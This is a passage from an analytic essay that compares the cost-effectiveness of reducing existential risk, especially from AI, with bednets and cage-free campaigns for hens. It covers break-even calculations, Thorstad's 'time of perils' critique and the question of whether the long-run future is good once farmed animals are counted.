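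Duffy estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000. That is about $52 per DALY, close to the figure used for saving human lives in the previous section. Cage-free campaigns avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 if hens have welfare ranges near Rethink Priorities' estimates, but 73 if a hen's range is only 1% to 4% of a person's.

Eleven of the twelve scenarios do better than bednets. But at Rethink's weights, helping hens does better than every scenario except the three that Duffy considers implausible. At the low weights, it does better than only scenarios 1 and 2. Duffy called two options competitive if they were within a factor of ten of each other. She also found that several scenarios look much worse to a donor who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing or doing harm.

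Duffy did not draw her scenarios from a sample of actual grants, and her plausibility labels depend on how many favourable assumptions a scenario makes, so her results do not show that eleven out of twelve real projects beat bednets. *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series in which her work appeared, did not find the series conclusive on whether existential risk should be the top priority.

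### The cut in risk needed to compete

Duffy's results can be used to calculate a break-even point, though her report does not do so. In most of her scenarios, dividing the DALYs per $1,000 by the expected basis points per $1 billion gives about 118.

Simple arithmetic explains the size of that number. Over 150 years, the middle of Duffy's range, a population of eight billion lives a total of 1.2 trillion years. One basis point of that is 120 million years, and dividing it by $1 billion gives 120 years per $1,000.

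Dividing each alternative by 118 shows how much risk a project must remove to match it:

| Alternative | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 19.1 | 0.16 |
| Hens, low weights | 73 | 0.6 |
| Hens, Rethink's weights | 1,132 | 9.6 |

An AI safety project is more cost-effective than bednets if it can remove a basis point of risk for less than about $6 billion. To be more cost-effective than spending on hens, it must do this for less than about $1.6 billion at low weights for hens, or about $100 million at Rethink's weights.

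The costs behind these figures are from 2023. The more recent range in the previous section, 0.3 to 2.4 DALYs per dollar for cage-free campaigns, would put the last break-even point at 2.5 to 20 basis points. With Grilo's preferred exponent of 0.5 for neuron counts, the break-even point would be about 1.2 basis points.

Because 118 and 120 are so close, the model seems to credit a project with nearly all the years of life in the period, as if the catastrophe would otherwise have struck at the start. A catastrophe halfway through would destroy only about half of those years, so a project would need to cut the risk twice as much to compete. Duffy acknowledges that timing matters and that her model doesn't account for it.

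### Counting only people alive today

Duffy's horizon includes many people who have not been born. Gregory Lewis left them out in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018). The 7.6 billion people alive when he wrote had an average of 32.5 years left to live, so in an extinction they would have lost 247 billion years of life. That is about a fifth of the total that Duffy's model implies.

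Lewis assumed a 1% chance of extinction over the century, or 0.01% a year, and that spending $1 billion would cut one year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%. His simulation gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. He called this a good buy because it compares well with extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but not the best one. At Duffy's figure for bednets, the same money would save more than 150 times as many years of life.

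As Lewis acknowledges, much of that gap comes from his cautious guess about what $1 billion can do. But his smaller total also makes each basis point worth less. With 247 billion years of life in the break-even calculation, a project would have to cut the risk by about 0.8 basis points per $1 billion to match bednets, and by 46 to match the hens at Rethink's weights.

A donor who counts only those alive today has to apply the same rule to hens. Laying hens live for a year or two, and campaigns mostly change the housing of birds that have not hatched yet, so the donor would ignore most of the benefit. The donor would ignore much less of the benefit of bednets, because charities hand them out soon after receiving a donation and many of the children they protect are already alive. A donor could instead count every person and animal that will exist whatever the donor does, which would include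 the future hens but also many of the people whom a later catastrophe would kill.

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland compared the causes by the cost of saving one life, counting only the present population:

| Work | Rough cost per life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| AI safety | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

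The highest figure is only 12 times the lowest, and Lifland thought estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. He concluded that the case for giving existential risk much higher priority than the alternatives may depend on caring about future people.

Several of his inputs are weak. For pandemics, he started from a published estimate that implied about $104,000 per life saved, then chose a figure about a hundred times lower, partly because the same work would also prevent smaller outbreaks. The AI figure assumes that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce a 10% risk to 9.9%. The animal figure relies on an estimate that weights chickens in proportion to their neurons, so using Rethink's weights instead would make animal welfare look far better. The table is a fair summary of people's guesses in 2022, but it can't show that the causes are equally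 cost-effective.

Leaving out the far future also narrows the gap between the estimated risks from AI and nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, 100 times his figure for nuclear war. Someone who cares about deaths in the next few generations would instead compare that 10% with about 5%, Ord's estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

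### When a short horizon favours building AI

Concern for people alive today can also be a reason to accept a high risk from AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that nearly all of them will die within several decades unless medicine improves dramatically. He assumes they have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might develop treatments that keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

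If the only alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be about 33%.

The choice between now and never is artificial, and Bostrom also models delays that give researchers time to make AI safer. For many settings of the model, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

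The simple version of the model has strange implications. Under it, killing 97% of humanity today would be acceptable if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years. It also treats a small chance of a very long life as equal to a certainty of a short one, but most people would refuse a gamble that gave them a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long and otherwise killed them immediately. Bostrom also tries versions in which extra years count for less and less, and still finds that high risks are often worth accepting.

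His assumptions make safety research more valuable too. Eight billion people with 1,400 years each have about 11 trillion years of life at stake. If $1 billion of research raised the chance of a safe outcome by 0.01 percentage points, it would gain about 1,100 years of life per $1,000, nearly as much as Duffy's figure for hens at Rethink's weights. So a donor can ignore future generations and still estimate very large benefits from AI safety, but only by assuming that AI will let people live for centuries.

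### Good buys for governments

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. The agencies base the value of saving one life on how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. In 2021 the Department of Transportation put that value between about $7 million and $16.5 million.

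Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. Their calculation for the United States goes like this:

- The package lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
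- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the test easily, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. The benefits of that cut are more than 20 times the cost, assuming a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

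The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a purely selfish society should spend on making AI safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones's first rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

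0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means that spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The risk is 1%, and the average American's remaining life is worth 180 times what a person consumes in a year. With these figures, society should spend about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

Jones then builds a fuller model in which spending is more effective, and the best share rises to 15.8%. Across ten million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, usually because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

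### Why a donor might still choose something else

Cost-benefit analysis shows whether a policy is worth more than it costs, but a donor wants to know whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. At the minimum effect that Shulman and Thornley assume, their package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, which is low by the Department of Transportation's standards. Counting all five billion people, not just Americans, it costs $80,000 per life, or $16,000 with the larger effect. The cheapest health programmes save a life for about $3,000.

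The gap is even larger in Jones's model. In his main case, spending a year of American output, about $28 trillion, would reduce the risk by 25 basis points. That is roughly 0.001 basis points per $1 billion, less than 1/150 of what the break-even calculation requires to match bednets. A rich country could therefore be right to spend a tenth of its income on AI safety while a donor would be right to buy bednets, because the country is paying to protect its own citizens and the donor can help anyone in the world.

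Donors can also pay for advocacy that changes what governments do. If $1 million of campaigning led a government to spend $100 million on the package, the donor's cost per life would fall from $80,000 to $800. Shulman and Thornley think people who care about the long-run future are well suited to this work, because few others would gain much personally from lobbying against a danger that everyone shares. But they do not estimate how much public money a dollar of lobbying would move, and a full estimate of the benefit would also have to subtract the good the government would otherwise have done with that money.

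### What projects are likely to achieve

There is no direct evidence that any project cuts existential risk by even 0.16 basis points per $1 billion. Researchers can check whether an AI company adopted a safety technique or a parliament passed a law, but they still have to guess how many basis points of risk that removes.

One common guess, 1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, rests on weak evidence. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01*, an online discussion, effective altruists debated how much they would pay to cut risk by one basis point. One answer was that they should fund any project that would reliably do so for about $100 million. Lifland later used figures from this kind of discussion as estimates of what projects achieve. A critic objected that donors' willingness to pay a price does not show that anyone can achieve the cut at that price, and that donors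 were probably willing to pay so much because they valued future generations.

One reader commenting on SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* was far more optimistic, and thought that work on slowing AI down could easily remove a basis point of risk for $1 million. At that rate, $1 billion would remove ten percentage points, so the figure could apply only to a few small grants.

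In the same unit, the assumptions look like this:

| Assumption | Basis points cut per $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones, main case | 0.001 |
| Lewis | 0.01 |
| Shulman and Thornley, government package | 0.025 to 0.125 |
| Lifland, AI safety | About 3 |
| Price that some donors would pay | 1 to 10 |
| Reader's guess for slowing AI | 1,000 |

The first three fall short of the 0.16 needed to match bednets. But Shulman and Thornley's figures are averages over a very large programme, and they expect its best parts to do much better. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of their budget. The catastrophe they consider could also leave billions of people alive, so removing a basis point of its risk saves fewer lives than removing a basis point of the risk Duffy considers.

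Even without the two most extreme rows, the assumptions differ by a factor of 1,000, while Duffy's two weights for hens differ by a factor of about 15. So settling the argument about hens would not establish whether AI safety was the better choice.

Rethink Priorities, which has built software for comparing causes, finds it implausible that any single project, even one costing $1 billion, would significantly reduce any threat. It also assumes a real chance that work on AI makes the danger worse. It warns that the software cannot give definitive comparisons, partly because choosing a range for an unknown number can hide how little anyone knows about it.

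The comparison also depends on how much money is already in the field. In a 2021 newsletter, 80,000 Hours suggested that the world might be able to remove one percentage point of existential risk for $10 billion, but that the next might cost more than $100 billion. Spending on the first point would reduce risk by 10 basis points per $1 billion, just enough to match the hens at Rethink's weights. Spending on the second would reduce it by less than 1 basis point per $1 billion, which still beats bednets but might not match the hens even at the low weights. Funding for AI safety has grown since then, so the cheapest opportunities may no longer be available.

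## The argument that civilisation's survival outweighs other goods

The comparisons in the previous section covered only a few generations. Many people who put AI safety first think this leaves out most of what is at stake, because humanity could last for millions of years. They rely on two separate arguments. The first is that survival comes before every other good, since nobody can cure a disease or close a factory farm in a world without people. The second is that so many people might live in the future that a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs anything else a donor could buy.

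### Survival as a precondition

The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion years, which Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, considers long enough to end disease, poverty and injustice for good. He thinks recent history makes this realistic. Before the Industrial Revolution, about 19 in 20 people lived on less than the equivalent of two dollars a day, compared with one in ten when he wrote. Reformers have also persuaded societies to care about more groups, including animals in the past sixty years. Extinction would end this progress, but it would also end animal farming, so the argument holds for animals only if later generations would treat them well.

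In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was "very much greater", because killing the last 1% would destroy humanity's future, according to a review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books.

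The same review complains that Ord does not fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to people now alive. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, offers an explanation in *The Afterlife* (2012). He argues that much of what people care about matters to them only because they expect others to live on after them. He uses two thought experiments, which are summarised on a Pomona College web page. In one, an asteroid will destroy humanity shortly after your own death. In the other, nobody dies early, but people stop having children and the species ends with the present generation. Most people who expect no life after death still care about their work and relationships, but Scheffler thinks that knowing humanity was about to end would produce widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair", according to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical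 Reviews.

If Scheffler is right, even someone who sees no value in creating new people has a strong reason to fear extinction. But his argument is about people's confidence that humanity will continue, and a grant that cut the risk by a billionth would not change that confidence.

All three philosophers give reasons to think extinction would be terrible, but a donor also needs to know how much the next dollar would change its probability. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the century and, if it does, a 50% chance of ending factory farming. The overall chance of ending factory farming is then 45%. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add 0.5 points to this, while raising the chance of ending factory farming given survival by one point would add 0.9. Both survival and reform are necessary, so the fact that survival is a precondition does not settle which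 to fund.

Ord would reply that reform can wait because, unlike extinction, a delay leaves a second chance. That is true of some reforms, but a hen caged this year will be dead before a later reform can help her. Survival does have the advantage of making many goods possible at once. A donor should add up the gains across all of them, which requires estimating how much good the future holds.

### Counting the people who could live

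Longtermists make that estimate, and many of them conclude that the future matters more than everything else combined. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and has most of its benefits there. Bostrom went further. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* quotes him as writing that one might argue that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

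The numbers behind such claims depend on where future people live and what counts as a person. Ord expects Earth alone to have room for trillions of human lives. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion stars, some of which will burn for trillions of years. The highest estimates also include digital minds (conscious beings running on computers) and reach 10⁵⁸ lives or more.

A ranking of causes posted online in 2026 shows how the argument works in dollars:

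- Suppose there is only one chance in 10¹⁸ that the future will hold 10⁵⁸ good lives. The expected number is still 10⁴⁰.
- Suppose $10 billion, enough to hire 10,000 people, cuts the risk of losing that future by 0.01 percentage points.
- Each dollar then cuts the risk by one part in 100 trillion, or 10⁻¹⁴.
- Multiplying 10⁻¹⁴ by 10⁴⁰ gives 10²⁶ expected lives per dollar.

About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The best health programmes save a life for $3,000, or roughly 0.0003 lives per dollar. On these figures, existential risk work does about 3 × 10²⁹ times as much good, a gap too large for any view about the welfare of hens to close.

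The assumed effect of spending is modest, at 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, less than the 0.16 needed to match bednets in the previous section. The result comes almost entirely from the figure of 10⁴⁰ lives.

The calculation also counts long-run effects for only one cause. A child saved from malaria may have descendants, and a law against cages may change how people treat animals for centuries. Nobody knows how large those effects are, but leaving them out while counting 10⁴⁰ lives for AI safety makes the comparison unfair. And the calculation assumes that once humanity avoids a catastrophe, no later one will cut its future short.

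### What happens if the danger never goes away

Humanity could avoid extinction this year and die out next year. To see how much this matters, suppose that every year carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and that each year humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − *r*, the chance of getting through two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

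*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

With a risk of 0.2% a year, this comes to 499 years' worth of value, even though the model sets no limit on how long humanity could last. That risk compounds to about 18% a century, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

If a project removed this year's risk completely, it would raise the chance of surviving the year by *r*. Surviving the year is worth *v* for the year itself plus *v*(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for everything after it, which adds up to *v* ÷ *r*. The gain is therefore *r* × *v* ÷ *r* = *v*, so the project would be worth one year of human life on Earth, however long the future could be.

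The level of risk cancels out because it has two opposite effects. When the risk is high, removing it for a year is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is shorter because the same danger returns the next year.

If a project removes only a fraction *f* of this year's risk, it gains *fv*. If it lowers the risk by an absolute amount *d*, such as 0.01 percentage points, it gains *dv* ÷ *r*.

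It is easy to confuse an absolute cut in risk with a proportional one. One reader of the 2026 ranking objected that its figures implied a cost of $10,000 per DALY, far worse than bednets. The reader multiplied the cut of 10⁻¹⁴ per dollar by 10 billion people living for one year, which gives 0.0001 years of life per dollar. That would be right if each dollar removed a fraction of 10⁻¹⁴ of the existing risk, *r*. But the ranking described an absolute cut, so the reader should also have divided by *r*. With *r* at 0.2%, each dollar gains 0.05 years of life, so a year of life costs $20.

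At that price, $1,000 buys 50 years of life. In Duffy's comparison, this is better than spending on bednets but worse than spending on hens, even at her low weights for hens. The correction makes spending on existential risk look 500 times more cost-effective, but the result is still more than 10²⁹ times smaller than the ranking's own, once the ranking's 10²⁶ lives are converted into years.

### Why high risk can be bad news for the argument

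In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad, who also criticised the argument about power-seeking AI, works through this model in centuries instead of years, taking the basic version from Ord. He argues that two claims often made together are in tension, although they seem to support each other: that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important, and that the risk is very high. In the simple model, cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth a hundred times less if the risk is 20% a century than if it is 0.2%. Cutting it by a fixed proportion is worth the same at either level.

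One natural response is that future centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them or live better. Thorstad tested several kinds of growth. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one:

| How value grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
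| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | About 75 million |

Growth raises every figure but raises the low-risk figures far more. The last row describes people settling space in all directions at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that such growth will begin soon, partly because demographers expect the human population to shrink.

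Lasting reductions in risk help less than one might expect. In the version without growth, if the starting risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every future century is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries. The larger cut would do a great deal of good, but far less than saving 10⁴⁰ lives. Few institutions last long enough to protect people a thousand years from now.

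The New York Review of Books points out the odd consequence that the more people do to protect the future, the more reason they have to sacrifice still more for it. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity can expect about six more centuries. Halving the risk permanently would add another six, halving it again would add twelve, and each further halving would add twice as much as the one before.

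### If the danger passes

These results all change if the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level. This is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk stays at 0.2% a year for a century and then drops to one in a million a year. Humanity has about an 82% chance of getting through the dangerous century, and if it does, it can expect about a million more years. Removing this year's risk is now worth

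0.002 × (91 + 0.82 × 1,000,000) ≈ 1,640 years

instead of one. The 91 is the expected value of the dangerous century itself, and nearly all the rest comes from the safe period. With the 2026 ranking's assumption about spending, the price of a year of life falls from $20 to just over a cent. A dollar then buys about 82 years, some 70 times what Duffy estimated for hens at Rethink Priorities' weights.

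One in a million a year is about one in 10,000 a century, which is roughly Ord's figure for all natural risks combined. So the example assumes that people will eventually remove almost every danger they have created. It also assumes that this takes only a century. Thorstad's calculations show how much both assumptions matter. His table assumes a risk of 20% in each dangerous century and gives the value, again in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

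| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive, because a long life may follow. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die even if they survive the first day, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

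Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, rebuilt the model in years and allowed the effects of a project to last for different lengths of time. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards. Halving the risk for five years is then worth about 28.6 years of the present world, compared with roughly two and a half if the higher risk lasted for ever. In the main version of the model, a second dangerous period reduces the value of acting now by only about a fifth, but a long series of such periods would be close to constant risk. Muñoz Morán also suspects that projects rarely lower the risk for more than 50 years.

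A donor who is unsure whether the danger will pass can average the two cases. Under the ranking's assumption about spending, existential risk work matches work on hens at Rethink Priorities' weights if the donor gives the million-year version about a 1.3% chance of being right and otherwise expects constant risk. Lewis's guess about how much money can reduce risk is ten times lower, which raises the required chance to about 14%. Jones's figure is ten times lower again, and with it existential risk work would fall short even if the time of perils were certain. The cost of reducing risk therefore still matters, unless the future is far larger than in this example.

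### Is this a time of perils?

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets gaining the power to destroy themselves through science. Some would set limits on what anyone may do with that power and survive this period, while others would perish.

Ord thinks humanity entered such a period with the first atomic bomb in 1945. People had survived asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for about 3,000 centuries, which is good evidence that natural risks are small. Nearly all of his one-in-six estimate comes from dangers that people have created, so people could also remove them. He adds that the present situation cannot last, because over the next few centuries humanity will either learn to protect itself or, in all likelihood, lose its future.

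The last point gives less support than it seems to. A high risk of extinction cannot last for ever, but it could end because extinction happens rather than because the world becomes safe. Thorstad also points out that the power of new technology, which is the reason for thinking the risk is high now, is a reason to expect it to rise as technology advances. Supporters of the hypothesis need to explain what would bring the risk down.

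Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will lower the risk by becoming wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who could become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the likely gains are too small. Governments that cared about everyone, not just their own citizens, would take extinction more seriously. But India and China each contain over 15% of the world's people, so for them unity would multiply the number of people at stake by less than seven, while the risk in the example above has to fall by a factor of 2,000.

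The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise mechanism. In his model, the risk at any time is

risk = *δ* × *C*^*ε* ÷ *H*^*β*

where *C* is what society produces for people to consume, *H* is what it produces for safety, and the other letters are constants. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose. It becomes rational to move workers and researchers into safety, so the risk may rise for a few centuries and then fall towards zero. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which first rises with a country's income and later falls.

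Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but finds three problems with it. First, the risks from dangerous AI and engineered diseases come from new technology, not from consumption, so they could keep growing even as people become less interested in consuming more. Second, research meant to make people safer can also be dangerous. For example, a way to deflect asteroids from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. Third, the model describes how a society would best allocate its resources, whereas each country would prefer to let the others pay for protection that everyone enjoys. Another possible weakness, raised in an online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum version of his argument, is that the result may depend mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk very quickly.

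Settling other planets would help most with natural disasters, since asteroids are unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession. Thorstad doubts that it would protect much against the main dangers people have created. An AI system able to take over the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars, and a group able to spread a lethal disease across one planet might get it to another. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but reaching them would take millennia.

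These objections show that no one has a good account of how the danger would end, but not that it will continue at a constant rate, which would itself be a remarkable coincidence. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving a billion years. Even a 1% chance of surviving that long would add 10 million years to the expected future, 20,000 times as much as the constant-risk model allows.

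However, a 1% chance of surviving a billion years is a stronger claim than it sounds. Over those 10 million centuries, the average risk would have to be only about one in two million per century, some 200 times lower than Ord's figure for natural risks alone. According to an online *Summary* of a later paper of his, Thorstad thinks leading models leave out important quantities and so overstate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude.

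The same reply argues that the constant risk might be lower than critics assume. One economist used 0.1% a year, and another thought that was at least ten times too high. A donor who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should average the expected futures rather than the rates. The expected future is about 1,000 years at 0.1% and about 10,000 at 0.01%, so the average is 5,500. This longer expected future makes a project more valuable only if the project removes the same absolute amount of risk at both rates. If it removes the same fraction, it gains *fv* at any constant rate, so uncertainty about the rate makes no difference. Muñoz Morán considers fractional cuts more realistic, because the last part of a risk is usually the hardest to remove.

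### Whether AI could bring lasting safety

Many people who worry about AI also expect it to end the danger to civilisation. They think AI that reliably does what people want could detect engineered diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a hostile system. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many separate questions about AI.

Rethink Priorities took up those questions in *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report by David Bernard. It lists 18 premises that a strong version of the argument may need. Some are about whether AI is dangerous now, and others are about whether the future will be large and good. Five concern lasting safety:

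- AI that serves people's aims is capable enough to deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop later AI systems that do not share those aims.
- It stays aligned indefinitely, through repeated changes and attempts to corrupt it.
- Nobody with bad aims ever gains control of it.
- No unknown danger appears that it cannot handle.

The first of these is hard to judge because no one knows whether future weapons will be easier to use than to stop. If attackers have the advantage, AI might have to watch everyone closely enough to prevent even one mistake, and people might not accept that. A system powerful enough to block every rival would also be very valuable to a dictator, which makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy. Faster technological progress could create new risks before anyone has dealt with the old ones.

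If the 18 premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.00038%. At 75% each, it would be 0.56%. Rethink Priorities offers these figures only as illustrations, because the premises are not independent. For example, an AI system able to stop engineered pandemics would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI. Some of the premises may also be unnecessary, and multiplying a long list of probabilities tends to make any conclusion look unlikely. Rethink Priorities still considers a low probability reasonable for this version of the hypothesis, though one supporter it quotes thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a state this secure.

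Part of this disagreement is about how much safety is enough. The million-year example only requires AI to reduce human-made risks to about the level of natural ones. The figure of 10⁴⁰ lives also requires AI to keep humanity safe for a very long time and help create either space colonies or large numbers of digital minds. A donor could reasonably put the chance of the first outcome at several per cent and the chance of the second far lower.

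The longtermist version of the argument can still dominate the calculation. Thorstad accepts that giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of one in 100,000 reduces the estimated value of longtermist projects only by a factor of 100,000, which may leave it ten billion times larger than that of the alternatives. Whether a donor should act on such a small chance depends on how much weight unlikely outcomes deserve.

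The hypothesis also affects which kind of AI work looks best. If AI is what will end the dangerous period, delaying it prolongs the time when a nuclear war or an engineered disease could end civilisation. Delay does much less harm if AI is the main danger and something else could bring safety.

### What counts as survival

The simple model has only two outcomes, survival and extinction, but a real catastrophe could leave humanity somewhere in between. Ord thinks New Zealand would probably come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact, so civilisation might well recover after Parfit's 99% war. The survivors might still have worse prospects than people today, since they would have to get through the age of dangerous technology again with less trust or fewer resources.

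*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* therefore argues that longtermists should consider how much a catastrophe changes humanity's chance of eventually flourishing, as well as whether humanity would recover. Suppose humanity now has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety, and a nuclear war that killed a tenth of all people would lower this to 49%. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a war at about 10% by 2100, so the expected loss is 0.1 percentage points. It also estimates a 0.01% chance that nuclear war directly causes an existential catastrophe, which would account for an expected loss of only 0.005 points. The drop from 50% to 49% is invented, but it shows how a small lasting setback, the kind of indirect harm that Shulman described, could matter more than the small chance of a direct existential catastrophe.

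AI raises a different problem, because it could replace humanity without ending civilisation. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of intelligent life that began on Earth, rather than humans specifically, and that life's potential for *desirable* development. AI systems that killed everyone and went on to settle the galaxy could count as such life. Whether they had destroyed the potential for desirable development would depend on whether they were conscious and how well their lives went.

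Someone who counts only human lives can treat such a takeover by AI as a total loss. This is harder for someone who relies on the largest estimates of future value, because those estimates depend on digital minds having good lives. If computers can support 10⁵⁸ lives worth living, some of those lives might exist in a civilisation that AI had taken by force, though the digital minds there might instead suffer or feel nothing. Scheffler's argument doesn't settle the question either, because AI successors might continue some human projects, such as science, while abandoning everything else people hoped to pass on.

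Suppose a civilisation run by AI would be 30% as valuable as one that people controlled. Each percentage point of AI takeover risk would then be as bad as a 0.7-point risk that nuclear war leaves no successors. This would strengthen the case for nuclear work only slightly, since Ord estimates that the existential risk from AI over the next century is 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

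## Whether survival is good once animals are counted

People who put survival first assume that the future will contain more good than bad. Counting animals makes that much less certain. If a chicken's suffering matters a good deal, and civilisation keeps factory farming for thousands of years or takes it to other planets, a longer future could contain more suffering than happiness. Preventing extinction would then do harm, and the enormous numbers in the previous section would measure that harm.

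### The balance today

A rough balance needs three numbers for each kind of creature: how many are alive at once, their welfare range, and their average welfare, which runs from −1 for the worst life such a creature could have to 1 for the best. The table uses Rethink Priorities' median welfare ranges and treats all land animals on factory farms as hens. The numbers of fish and shrimps are round guesses.

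| | Alive at once | Welfare range | Average welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 billion | 1 | 0.6 | 4.8 billion |
| Land animals on factory farms | 23 billion | 0.332 | −0.5 | −3.8 billion |
| Farmed fish | 100 billion | 0.056 | −0.44 | −2.5 billion |
| Farmed shrimps | 200 billion | 0.031 | −0.4 | −2.5 billion |
| Everyone in the table | | | | −4.0 billion |

The total is negative, but it would not take much to change that. Lowering all the animals' welfare ranges by 45% would bring it to zero, and Rethink Priorities itself suggests a discount of 25% to 50%. With Grilo's preferred exponent of 0.5 for neuron counts, a hen's range drops to 0.05 and the total becomes positive, even if fish keep their weight from the table.

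The averages in the fourth column come from a similar calculation, posted online, for every year from 1961 to 2021. They rest partly on a charity's index of animal welfare and partly on the author's judgement. By this estimate, the world's balance was positive for about 20 years, then fell below zero and continued to fall at a growing rate as farms raised more chickens, fish and shrimps. One reader thought the inputs were essentially made up. Another replied that most people would rather add a good year to one human life than to the lives of four chickens or 33 shrimps, and that with more conventional weights the balance would be positive and rising.

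MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, also suggests that the suffering caused by animal farming may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

Even an accurate balance for today would count against survival only if later centuries resembled this one. The balance also leaves out wild animals, which far outnumber the people and animals in the table.

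### Reasons to expect a bad future

In *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, O'Brien (2024) argues that the basic argument for longtermism applies to animals at least as well as to people. Browning and Veit (2025) agree in *Longtermism and Animals*, mainly because animals far outnumber people. There are about 100,000 vertebrates for every person, nearly all of them in the sea. One low estimate of the number of future people is 10¹⁵, roughly the number of vertebrates in the oceans now.

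Browning and Veit describe two ways humanity might take animals with it when it settles space. Settlers could farm animals for protein, or they could terraform planets, which means changing the air and climate until life can survive there. A few founding animals would soon become a large population.

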